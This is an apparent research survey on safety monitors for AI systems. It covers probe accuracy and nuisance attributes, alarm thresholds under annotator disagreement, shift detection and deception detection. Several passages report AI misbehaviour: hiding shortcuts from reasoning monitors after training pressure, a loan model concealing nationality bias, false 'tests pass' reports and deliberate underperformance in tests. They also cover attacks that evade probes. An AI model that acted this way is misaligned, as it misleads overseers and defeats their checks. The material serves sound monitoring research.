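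The score of a "service" probe with an AUROC of about 0.96 could move 83% of the way from one class to the other when only the food opinion changed. As a control, swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved scores by just 0.01 to 0.06. Accuracy didn't reliably indicate which probes were affected, as its rank correlation with sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. Editing the service opinion didn't distinguish the probes either, because all of the most accurate ones responded to it as they should.

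The first-person result may matter most for oversight. People use "I" and "my" about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, but the probes learned to link those words to sentiment when the training sample contained that correlation. They relied on it more than on negation, which does occur more often in negative reviews. An accidental correlation in a training set, such as one created by a habit of the language model that wrote the examples, can therefore distort a probe as much as a real-world correlation.

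Klein then trained probes on balanced data, in which the nuisance was equally common in both classes. This removed most of the systematic effect. On the biographies and product reviews, the net shift for the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero. The restaurant probes improved less. With Qwen, food edits still moved a typical probe's score by an average of 0.25 per review, though in both directions, so the movements mostly cancelled out. This may be partly because the model's activations for good service and good food point in similar directions (a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83), which balancing the examples doesn't change.

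The sizes of these effects are less certain than their existence. Klein counted an edit only if two LLM judges agreed that it had changed the nuisance and left the target alone, and only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits passed. Changing this filter noticeably shifts the range for restaurants. The 90% correlation is also stronger than the natural one for restaurants, though close to the real figures for surgeons and nurses. Even at 70%, however, the most accurate Qwen probes for service had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54.

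### Testing a harassment probe

A team can turn Klein's experiment into a routine, starting with a list of what tends to accompany harassment in its own data. The list will probably include swearing, mentions of minority groups, the names of politicians, the chatbot's refusal at the end of the conversation, and the style of whichever model wrote the examples. What belongs on it depends on how the team defines harassment. Cisco's specification treats slurs as inherently severe, so a slur aimed at a real person is part of the concept, but a slur that a victim quotes while asking for help is a nuisance. A probe that passes a test for swearing may still be responding to a nuisance that isn't on the list.

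The next step is to balance the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 harassing and 1,000 harmless conversations, with swearing in 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. The team needs to add harassing conversations without swearing and harmless ones with swearing until swearing is equally common in both groups. If a language model writes the new examples, it should write some for all four combinations of harassment and swearing, or its style becomes another nuisance variable. Balancing can reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary traffic, where swearing does help to predict harassment, but it benefits users who swear without harassing anyone.

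Before trusting the probe, the team should calculate its AUROC on conflicting cases alone, meaning polite harassment and harmless swearing. In Klein's restaurant experiment, the most accurate Qwen probes scored only 0.44 to 0.69 on such cases. A score below 0.5 means that the "service" probe usually ranked bad service with good food above good service with bad food. Klein also trained toxicity probes on online comments in which toxicity was correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate of these probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither, so a monitor that used one would flag people for discussing their own religion.

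Conflicting cases are also useful for choosing between probes. Picking the probe that did best on them, instead of the one with the best ordinary AUROC, cut the sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 for Qwen. Klein reduced it to 0.34 by adding a type of probe that first removes the direction along which the nuisance varies from the activations. This lowered AUROC by 0.007. But testing on conflicting cases isn't enough by itself. In those cases swearing is always absent when harassment is present, so a probe that detected only clean language would score a perfect 1.

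Finally, the team should edit one attribute at a time. It could delete the swearing from a threatening conversation but keep the threats, or add swearing to a harmless conversation. It could then compare the change in the probe's score with the change after a neutral rewording. The edits themselves need checking. When Klein deliberately added changes in the strength of an opinion, one LLM judge accepted 58% to 68% of them, while two judges together accepted at most 18%. Some attributes can't be changed alone. In the online comments, replacing one group with another often altered the claim, as when a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple. The two judges accepted only 13% of these swaps in one direction and 29% in the other.

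### How the examples fix the concept

Those checks deal with nuisances that somebody can name, but the choice of examples also affects what a probe measures in less obvious ways. In an early demonstration, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined a network that recognises scenes in photographs. The study used two collections of labelled photos, and with each it looked for a direction in the network's activations for each of 32 concepts, such as "box" and "ceiling". The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of only 0.078.

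They suspect that the collections were too different. Dogs appear in 12% of the photos in one and 0.5% in the other, and the explanation for "corn field" built from the first collection gave weight to dogs. The low cosine means that neither "box" direction is *the* network's concept of a box, though the two might still agree about most photos, because a network can encode the same information in several places. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the data the network was trained on. For a monitor, it would make more sense to choose examples that resemble the traffic it will check.

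In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) build their example sets for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy much more deliberately, which they call "delineating" a concept. They cite prototype theory, the account of categories that grew out of Rosch's work, but their working definition of a concept is a set of features that determines membership, which sounds more like the classical view.

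The researchers drafted a definition and asked a language model for examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher then labelled the examples using both the draft and intuition. When they noticed themselves relying on a feature the definition lacked, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage. A language model then wrote thousands of matched pairs, and both members of each pair imitated the grammar of the same passage from an old book. In one pair, Jake announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah posts "I need the followers to see this". The researchers threw out pairs containing giveaway words such as "ambitious" or "aspire".

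The matching controls for sentence structure, but a probe can still do well using vocabulary alone. A probe for ambition on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B was right 91% of the time. A probe on the average of the individual word vectors, before the model combined them, was right 87% of the time. The middle-layer activations were more useful in longer stories, where the probe's score rose above 0.5 in the sentences that implied ambition and fell again afterwards. Averages of the word vectors over the text so far couldn't follow those changes.

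The negative examples also affect what a probe measures. Abdelwahab and colleagues told the generator that the negative texts must not relate to the concept or show its opposite, so few of them should describe people who lack ambition or have given up on a goal. A probe that responded to any talk of goals and careers could do well on this data, so its accuracy doesn't justify the narrower name "ambition". A harassment probe trained on abuse, with recipes as the negatives, would have the same problem. Such a probe needs negatives that come close to harassment, such as harsh reviews and quoted threats.

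The check on the language model's labels also left out borderline cases. Four annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then dropped 37 texts because of weak agreement or doubts about the label, and used the other 360 to check the language model that labelled the full dataset. The model labelled 98% of them correctly. That figure covers only clear cases, so it doesn't show how the model labelled the borderline texts that the probe also learned from.

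### Learnability and the number of concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the parts of a scene can be harder to detect than the scene itself. Their network's features identified bathrooms more reliably than toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs or screen doors. Across the whole dataset, the median concept scored 7.6% on a standard measure of detection, while the median scene scored 37.5%. This may be because a bathroom fills the photo while a toilet takes up one corner. Cisco's definition of harassment also has separate elements, including a real target and personal hostility. Personal hostility may likewise be harder to detect than harassment as a whole, so each element's probe needs its own test before anyone combines them.

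Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied how many concepts people can use at once, by showing 125 people photos with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and asking which were present. People spotted 72% of the concepts in the photo when the list had 8, but 57% when it had 32, and they spent nearly three times as long on each photo. The researchers recommend fewer than 32, but their results don't show a threshold there. Most of the decline came between 8 and 16, and they didn't test recognition with longer lists. The finding also applies to lists that a person has to work through, so a computer can still run hundreds of probes on a conversation, as long as the reviewer sees only the few that raised an alarm.

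### Whether scores follow typicality

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a probe's score rises with typicality, so a team can't assume that a middling score is a sign of a borderline case. The labels are 0 and 1, so a textbook case of stalking and a barely qualifying insult both count as 1, and training pushes both scores upwards. Scores will still vary among the positives, but may do so for reasons other than typicality. In the table at the start, the threats with swearing score 1.5 and the polite threats score 1, though nobody has judged the threats with swearing to be better examples of harassment.

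There is little direct evidence on whether probe scores match human typicality ratings. Abdelwahab and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a sign that the concept is present, and they didn't compare scores with human ratings. The closest large study, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), tested models' word representations without training any probes. It used 1,049 items from the experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, and grouped them by how similar their representations were in more than 40 models. The groups matched the human categories far better than chance, but the correlation with human typicality was below 0.2 for most models. The study calculated this correlation from the input layer, where a word has no context, so later layers might show a higher one.

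Other studies suggest that models do contain graded information. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) measured how readily models accepted sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" in Italian. The models picked out the better example more often when people clearly favoured one. They did worse when the two examples were close, which is where a monitor would need the help. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations drawn from language models matched human ratings that change with context, and sorting objects by their similarity to a category's average was about 91% accurate. But a model can sort well without having good internal structure. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) note that a model could tell posts from different mental-health forums apart by their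 jargon and style, so they compared the distances between forums with a separate table of symptoms. The two corresponded even after the researchers allowed for emotional tone, style and topic.

A team could test its own probe by asking annotators to rate how typical 100 cases of harassment are, then correlating the ratings with the probe's scores. All 100 should be cases that everyone accepts as harassment. If the sample included unrelated texts such as recipes, these would get both low ratings and low scores, so the probe would seem to track typicality even if it had learned only to separate harassment from everything else.

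Training on graded labels is another option. *BoRP* (2026) describes a probe that predicts the scores, from 1 to 5, that experts give whole conversations. Agreement on the labels was unusually high (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90), but the researchers still had to stop the predictions from bunching around the middle scores. Graded labels may help less with disputed concepts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three hate-speech detectors, one trained on majority labels, one on the distribution of annotators' votes, and one on each annotator's labels separately. None was accurate on posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive, although one was suitably uncertain about them.

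### Cyberattack requests in new forms

Kramár and colleagues built probes to catch cyberattack requests to Gemini, and gave them a harder test by deliberately changing the form of the inputs. The training data included conflicting cases, which were legitimate security questions about hacking that experts had chosen because they resembled attacks. It did not include very long prompts, attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), or attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story.

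The table compares the averaged linear probe with two other designs. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in its average. The other, which the team selected for further work, calculates such weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

| Test | Linear | Attention | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
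| Attacks with jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Attacks hidden in stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% |

The three probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, the attention probe failed almost as badly as the linear one. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the share of attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times the resources. The selected design solved most of the problem without any long training examples. Taking the highest score can also cause more false alarms on longer texts, because they offer more chances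 for one. One related design missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The jailbreak row is odd because the selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain attacks but only 2.4% of attacks from the same set after the jailbreaks were added. If the probe measured only the attack, a disguise shouldn't make detection easier. The wording of the jailbreaks may raise the score by itself, which helps to catch attackers but would make that wording a nuisance attribute. Testing the probe on harmless requests with the same wording would show whether the wording raises the score.

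The stories test the opposite kind of conflict, attacks that don't look like typical attacks, and all three probes missed more than 40% of them. You would expect this if the probes relied partly on the vocabulary of hacking. But vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the stories were also harder for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, which missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 20.7% of the stories.

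### Readable and used

Even a probe that tracks the right concept may read information the model doesn't use. For example, the activations can encode whether a question mentions a dog even if the model's answer doesn't depend on dogs. Klein's edits change the text, which shows what a probe's score responds to. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

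Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds recurring patterns in activations. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

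The contrast was weaker when they chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12% of answers, and the probe's own features changed 8.5%. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "true" to "false" and 4 switched the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true.

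A probe can also be accurate at layers that don't affect the behaviour under study. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks at every layer of the model Chameleon-7B, apparently from surface words such as "true" and "and", but only some layers had a causal effect on the behaviour. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be the wrong place to intervene.

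A direction can control a model's behaviour without standing for the right concept. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered models towards 11 behaviours by adding a direction to the activations, with a strength that adapted to the context. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions taken from trained probes succeeded 87% of the time, and random directions succeeded 72% of the time. As detectors, the probes' directions were 96% accurate on average across layers and the random ones 66%, but a random direction reached 92% at its best layer. A probe's 92% accuracy at a hand-picked layer may therefore be no better than a random direction's, so a team should run random directions on the same test for comparison.

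Whether the model has to use the signal that a probe reads depends on what the monitor is for. To catch users who ask for help with harassment, a probe only has to detect what is in their messages. A monitor for sabotage or deception is supposed to reveal what the model itself is doing, so a signal that plays no part in the model's decisions can be misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) suggests that while a model writes out its reasoning, a probe may pick up the answer the model is about to mention, which may not be its final answer. A coding agent that considers deleting a failing test but decides against it could set off a sabotage probe for the same reason.

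## Setting alarm thresholds when membership is a matter of degree

A probe gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, but the operator has to do something definite, such as suspend the account, ask a person to look, or do nothing. Decision theory offers a rule for where to draw the line. Let p be the probability that a conversation is a violation, M the cost of missing a violation, and F the cost of acting on a harmless conversation. Doing nothing costs p × M on average and acting costs (1 − p) × F, so acting is cheaper when

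p > F / (F + M)

The same score can need different thresholds for different actions. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time, the operator should ask for a review whenever p, the probability of a threat, exceeds 10%. If suspending an innocent user is nine times as bad as missing a threat, the operator should suspend the user only when p exceeds 90%.

The rule assumes that each conversation either is or isn't a violation. Borderline cases don't fit that assumption, and they can make up most of the alarms.

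### Alarms from a million conversations

Here is an invented example.

| Group | Conversations | Share flagged | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear violations | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 7.6% |
| Borderline | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 84.2% |
| Clearly fine | 979,000 | 0.1% | 979 | 8.2% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 11,879 | 100% |

The monitor does well on clear cases, yet only about one alarm in 13 is a clear violation. Doing better on clear cases would hardly help, because even if the monitor never flagged a clearly fine conversation, clear violations would still be only 8.3% of the alarms, or about one in 12.

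Contested cases do outnumber clear ones in real data, though perhaps not by 20 to 1. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people rated online comments "slightly" or "moderately" toxic 39% of the time and "very" or "extremely" toxic 8% of the time. In another study, 5% of 24,000 tweets were labeled hate speech by most of their annotators, but only 1.3% by all of them.

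Suppose the team tightens the definition, so that 18,000 of the borderline conversations become clearly fine and 2,000 stay borderline. The monitor then raises 900 + 1,000 + 997 = 2,897 alarms, and the share that are clear violations rises to 31%. But the 18,000 reclassified conversations now produce 18 alarms instead of 9,000. If one in ten of them does real harm, that is 1,800 harmful conversations, more than all the clear violations, and the monitor catches about two of them. The error rates won't include this loss, because the new definition counts all 1,800 as fine. Cisco's first definition of harassment excluded real cases in the same way.

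Splitting a broad concept into narrow ones carries a similar risk. In the 2021 study of online comments, people who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. Separate monitors for threats and insults can both miss a comment like that.

The team could instead keep the old definition and raise the threshold. If the higher threshold flags 70% of clear violations, 10% of borderline cases and 0.01% of the rest, the monitor raises 2,798 alarms, a quarter of them for clear violations. It misses 200 clear violations that it used to catch. It also still raises 2,000 alarms for borderline cases, and these may not be the worst borderline cases, depending on what the score measures.

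### Degree, share and confidence

Three numbers are easy to confuse here. The degree of membership is how fully a case falls under the concept. The share of yeses is the proportion of people who would apply the word to the case. The monitor's confidence is the probability, implied by its score, that the case has a positive label. All three run from 0 to 1, and for many cases they are close, but they can diverge.

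| Invented conversation | Degree, as each person judges it | Share who say yes | Monitor's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sarcastic insult to a coworker | Everyone says about 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Thirty friendly messages after being told to stop | Half say 0, half say 1 | 50% | 0.04 |
| A plain threat in a dialect missing from the training data | Everyone says 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

An operator who sees only the monitor's confidence can't tell the insult from the threat, though they require different fixes. Handling the insult requires a clearer cut-off, and handling the threat requires more training examples. Handling the friendly messages requires choosing a criterion. No sensible threshold would catch them, because the monitor learned to detect hostile language.

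The average degree can mislead too. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give an example from a dataset in which four people rated how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is weakly positive, although no one gave a weakly positive rating. If all four had answered 1, the average would be almost the same, but the share of positive ratings would be 100% instead of 50%.

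A monitor's confidence carries some information about the share of people who would apply a label. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found on three sets of social media posts that toxicity models trained on a single label per post became less confident as annotators disagreed more. But this relationship depends on how many annotators vote on each label. Suppose 60% of people would call a post toxic. A majority of a random panel of five would call it toxic 68% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 101 would do so 98% of the time. A monitor that correctly predicted the probability of the larger panel's verdict would be 98% confident that the post is toxic, even though 40% of people would disagree.

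### Majority labels and the ceiling on accuracy

If 60% of people say yes to a case, a monitor can match at most 60% of them, which it does by flagging the case. If p is the share who say yes to each case, the highest possible agreement with individual people is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all cases. In the invented set of a million conversations, where people are evenly split on every borderline one, that ceiling is 99% because nearly all the conversations are clearly fine. On the borderline conversations alone, it is 50%. If one person labelled each conversation, about 10,000 of the 11,000 yeses would fall on borderline ones, so a monitor that flagged every clear violation and nothing else would miss 91% of the yeses.

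Teams usually miss this ceiling because they test against majority labels, where a vote of three to two counts as a plain yes. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much the ceiling matters, after first separating lasting disagreement from slips. If a person departs from their own usual answer with probability q, they contradict themselves on a repeated question with probability 2q(1 − q), so the rate of self-contradiction gives q. The Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments contains about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so q is about 18%.

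An imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label has an AUROC of 1 against majority labels by definition. Against individual people's usual answers, after correcting for slips, its AUROC was 0.73. Its true-positive rate was 49%, so just over half of the "toxic" judgements came from people the majority had outvoted. A real model that scored 0.973 on majority labels scored 0.726 on individual ones. The ceiling was much higher where people share a concept. The imaginary classifier agreed with people 99.7% of the time about which sense of a word a sentence used, but only 63% of the time about whether an article was credible.

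The 0.73 figure is a softer limit than it looks, partly because it depends on how you estimate slips. Another method gave 0.81. More importantly, the imaginary classifier outputs only yes or no, so it gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people call toxic and one that nobody does. A detector that scored them 0.4 and 0 would rank them correctly and have a higher AUROC. Disagreement among labelers strictly limits the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, but a monitor can still learn which cases are more contested.

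### Soft labels

A soft label records how much annotators disagree. If three out of five annotators say yes, the label is 0.6, and training penalises the monitor for scoring far from 0.6. The operator can then set the threshold to flag, for example, anything that at least 30% of people would object to. How many objections are enough is a policy choice that people can debate openly.

Setting an alarm threshold on the share of people who would apply a label only works if models can predict that share. Leonardelli and colleagues organised a competition on this in 2025, with 15 teams and four datasets. Teams could predict the spread of answers to each item or what each annotator would say. The largest dataset had 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and about five people had judged whether each reply was ironic. The best system's predicted share was off by about 21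 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every exchange the same split. For individual answers, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time. No other team did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

These results are weak, but part of the error comes from using small panels. On an evenly split case, the vote of five people differs from the true share by about 19 points on average, through chance alone. A team that wants to train on soft labels, or to check them, needs more than the usual three to five annotators on contested cases.

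The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's labels and then pooled the predictions, even when the task was to predict the spread of labels. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while age, gender and similar facts made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, got better results by including nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition gives little evidence about how well these systems would predict people absent from that data, such as a chatbot's users.

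### Choosing whose answers count

The 30% of annotators who object to a post may be scattered at random, or they may include nearly everyone in the group that the post attacks. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object to soft labels because such labels record how many people disagree, but not who. Their alternative is a model that predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The operator specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men drawn evenly from four ethnic groups. The program draws annotators who fit, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with fresh draws and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

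Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The proportion of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and using the juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The method predicts how each juror would rate a comment, and its predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, against 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. Whether the new verdicts were better depends on whether the moderators chose the right people.

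This approach needs a record of each annotator's labels. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, use only the annotator's demographic group and the group that the post targets. Their model predicts how each group would judge a post, and the operator sets weights that add up to 1:

P(toxic) = Σ (weight of group a) × P(toxic according to group a)

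Suppose the model gives 0.8 for the targeted group and 0.3 for each of three others. With equal weights, the result is 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the monitor lets the post through. With all the weight on the targeted group, the result is 0.8, and the monitor flags the post. The operator can change the weights at any time without retraining.

Gupta and colleagues tested the model on a collection of hate speech from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, giving all the weight to annotators of the targeted race. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of toxic posts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The model's F1 averaged 0.65 across four racial groups, compared with 0.55 for a method that adds the annotator's group to the text as extra words and 0.49 for one that models only the target. The largest gap between groups in the share of toxic posts caught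 was 17 points, compared with 23 and 29 for the other two methods. The model still missed 47% of toxic posts targeting Asian people, the group it served worst. When a program had to work out which group a post targeted, as it would in live traffic, F1 fell to 0.59. The researchers left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because there were too few examples, so the method could not take the views of some small minorities into account.

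Race may also be the wrong way to group annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping them by how they label instead. That seems a better fit for disputes like the one over friendly but unwanted messages, because people who care about persistence may differ in race and age.

### A middle band for human review

Reviewing a conversation does less harm than wrongly suspending someone, so an operator can use two thresholds. The system acts automatically above the upper one, does nothing below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person. Here is one way the 11,879 alarms might divide.

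| Group | Automatic action | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear violations | 700 | 200 |
| Borderline | 200 | 9,800 |
| Clearly fine | 98 | 881 |
| Total | 998 | 10,881 |

About 70% of the automatic actions now concern clear violations, compared with under 8% of the alarms before. The reviewers' job is much worse, because they have to read 10,881 conversations, of which only one in 54 is a clear violation. At five minutes each, that takes about 900 hours. An LLM judge could read the conversations in the band first, as in the combined system that Kramár and colleagues tested, but if the judge's definition were vague, its decisions would be arbitrary too.

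Human reviewers may not settle borderline cases either. Gordon and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. If reviewers split evenly over the 9,800 borderline conversations, what happens to a user depends on which reviewer gets the case. Review helps when the reviewer has information the monitor lacked, such as the history between two users, or the authority to make a ruling that binds later cases. Otherwise the band mostly adds cost. Nobody will read the other 10,000 borderline conversations, because they fell below the lower threshold.

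Conformal prediction can set the edges of the band from labelled examples. For each conversation it produces a set of plausible labels, with cut-offs chosen so that the set contains the correct label in, say, 90% of cases. The system uses the label if the set contains exactly one, and a person decides if it contains both or neither. The 90% guarantee holds only while new conversations resemble the labelled ones. "Correct" means matching the assigned label, so a majority label still hides a split vote.

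### When the traffic changes

A threshold that suits one month's traffic may not suit the next month's. If a bitter election campaign tripled the borderline conversations in the example to 60,000, the same monitor and threshold would raise 31,839 alarms, and the share of alarms that were clear violations would fall from 7.6% to 2.8%.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an automatic warning for such changes that needs no new labels. It compares 100 or 200 early scores with the same number of recent ones. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of the early scores but only 55% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the largest difference is at least 0.35. The warning goes off when the largest difference exceeds a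 limit set using streams in which nothing changed.

Across 800 runs, with four safety classifiers and five types of change, the method detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching unchanged stream 86.8% of the time. With samples of 100, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong reset the alarm threshold using similar traffic.

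In this test, the stream changed drastically, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The election's effect on traffic would be much harder to detect. Raising borderline conversations from 2% to 6% of traffic can shift the shares by at most 4 points, but two samples of 100 have to differ by about 19 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. An operator would need samples of several thousand to detect the smaller shift. The method can also miss a loss of accuracy, because it only detects changes in scores. If users start to harass each other in slang that the monitor scores as harmless, the scores may hardly move.

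Leong also tried to repair a conformal review band automatically after a warning, by giving more weight to the labelled examples that most resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the repair failed without any sign of failure, because the program could tell old and new prompts apart so easily that it gave every labelled example the same minimum weight. Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers helped on one type of change, raising the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat that measurement for the other types. After a warning, it is therefore safer to have people label a fresh sample, including conversations below the lower threshold, and to set both thresholds again.

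Training can also change what a monitor has to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. Terms for taking shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for shortcut terms would probably have raised fewer alarms as the problem grew.

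## Monitoring for deception, a concept about mental states

A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it may be hiding the shortcut, or it may have left out a detail. Overseers want to know which, because a model that hides things can also defeat other checks. It could behave well in safety tests and badly afterwards, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities. Deception is probably the concept overseers most want a monitor to detect, and it is one of the hardest to label.

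*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in somebody in order to achieve some outcome. Suppose a coding agent reports that a test passed when it never ran the test. The log shows that the report is false, but under this definition the agent deceived its user only if it was trying to make the user believe something false for some purpose. It may instead have confused this test with another one, or it may end every job with "all tests pass" because its training rewarded cheerful reports, regardless of what the user will believe. Calling the report deceptive is therefore a claim about the agent's beliefs and goals, which the log doesn't record.

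### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in the 1980s for deception in animals.

| Level | Animal or human example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | An opossum plays dead when threatened | A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice does so |
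| Strategic | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | A model underperforms in a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed |

A stick insect looks like a twig and can't change that. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards.

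It can be hard to tell habit from strategy. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out and play. It has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on in the same way, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing what they tell it about its audience.

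As an example of an unclear case, Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the final decision. The researchers who built the model deliberately biased the data so that training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its use of nationality, or training may have given it a reflex to write harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the task is so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

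A bank would want to stop the harmful loan model either way, but the distinction matters for testing a detector, because strategic deception and reflex may have little in common inside a model. A detector that recognised every strategic lie might miss the loan model, and its results would be hard to interpret if the test set mixed the two. Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because developers have other tools for the rest. Developers can measure flattery, for example, and train it away, but a strategically deceptive model may behave in ways that defeat the measurement.

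### Role-play and changed beliefs

Developers train most chatbots to be honest, so researchers who need examples of deception often give a model a role to play. In one scenario from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character that it was, and added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since it seemed to treat the prompt as a creative-writing exercise. When they asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher.

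A model may also say something false because it is following an instruction. In an early version of another benchmark, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. The wrong answer alone looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but a model that was trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say what it was doing.

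Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, it said that it was Qwen. The researchers think the prompt changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answer was an honest mistake, though someone who knows that it is Gemini might call it a lie. They could get Gemini to give up the claim only with extensive questioning and strong evidence, or with prompts that resembled jailbreaks. By contrast, it readily dropped the Qwen identity if the instructions had said "Pretend you are Qwen", and after a MASK scenario it almost always dropped its role when told "You can stop roleplaying now".

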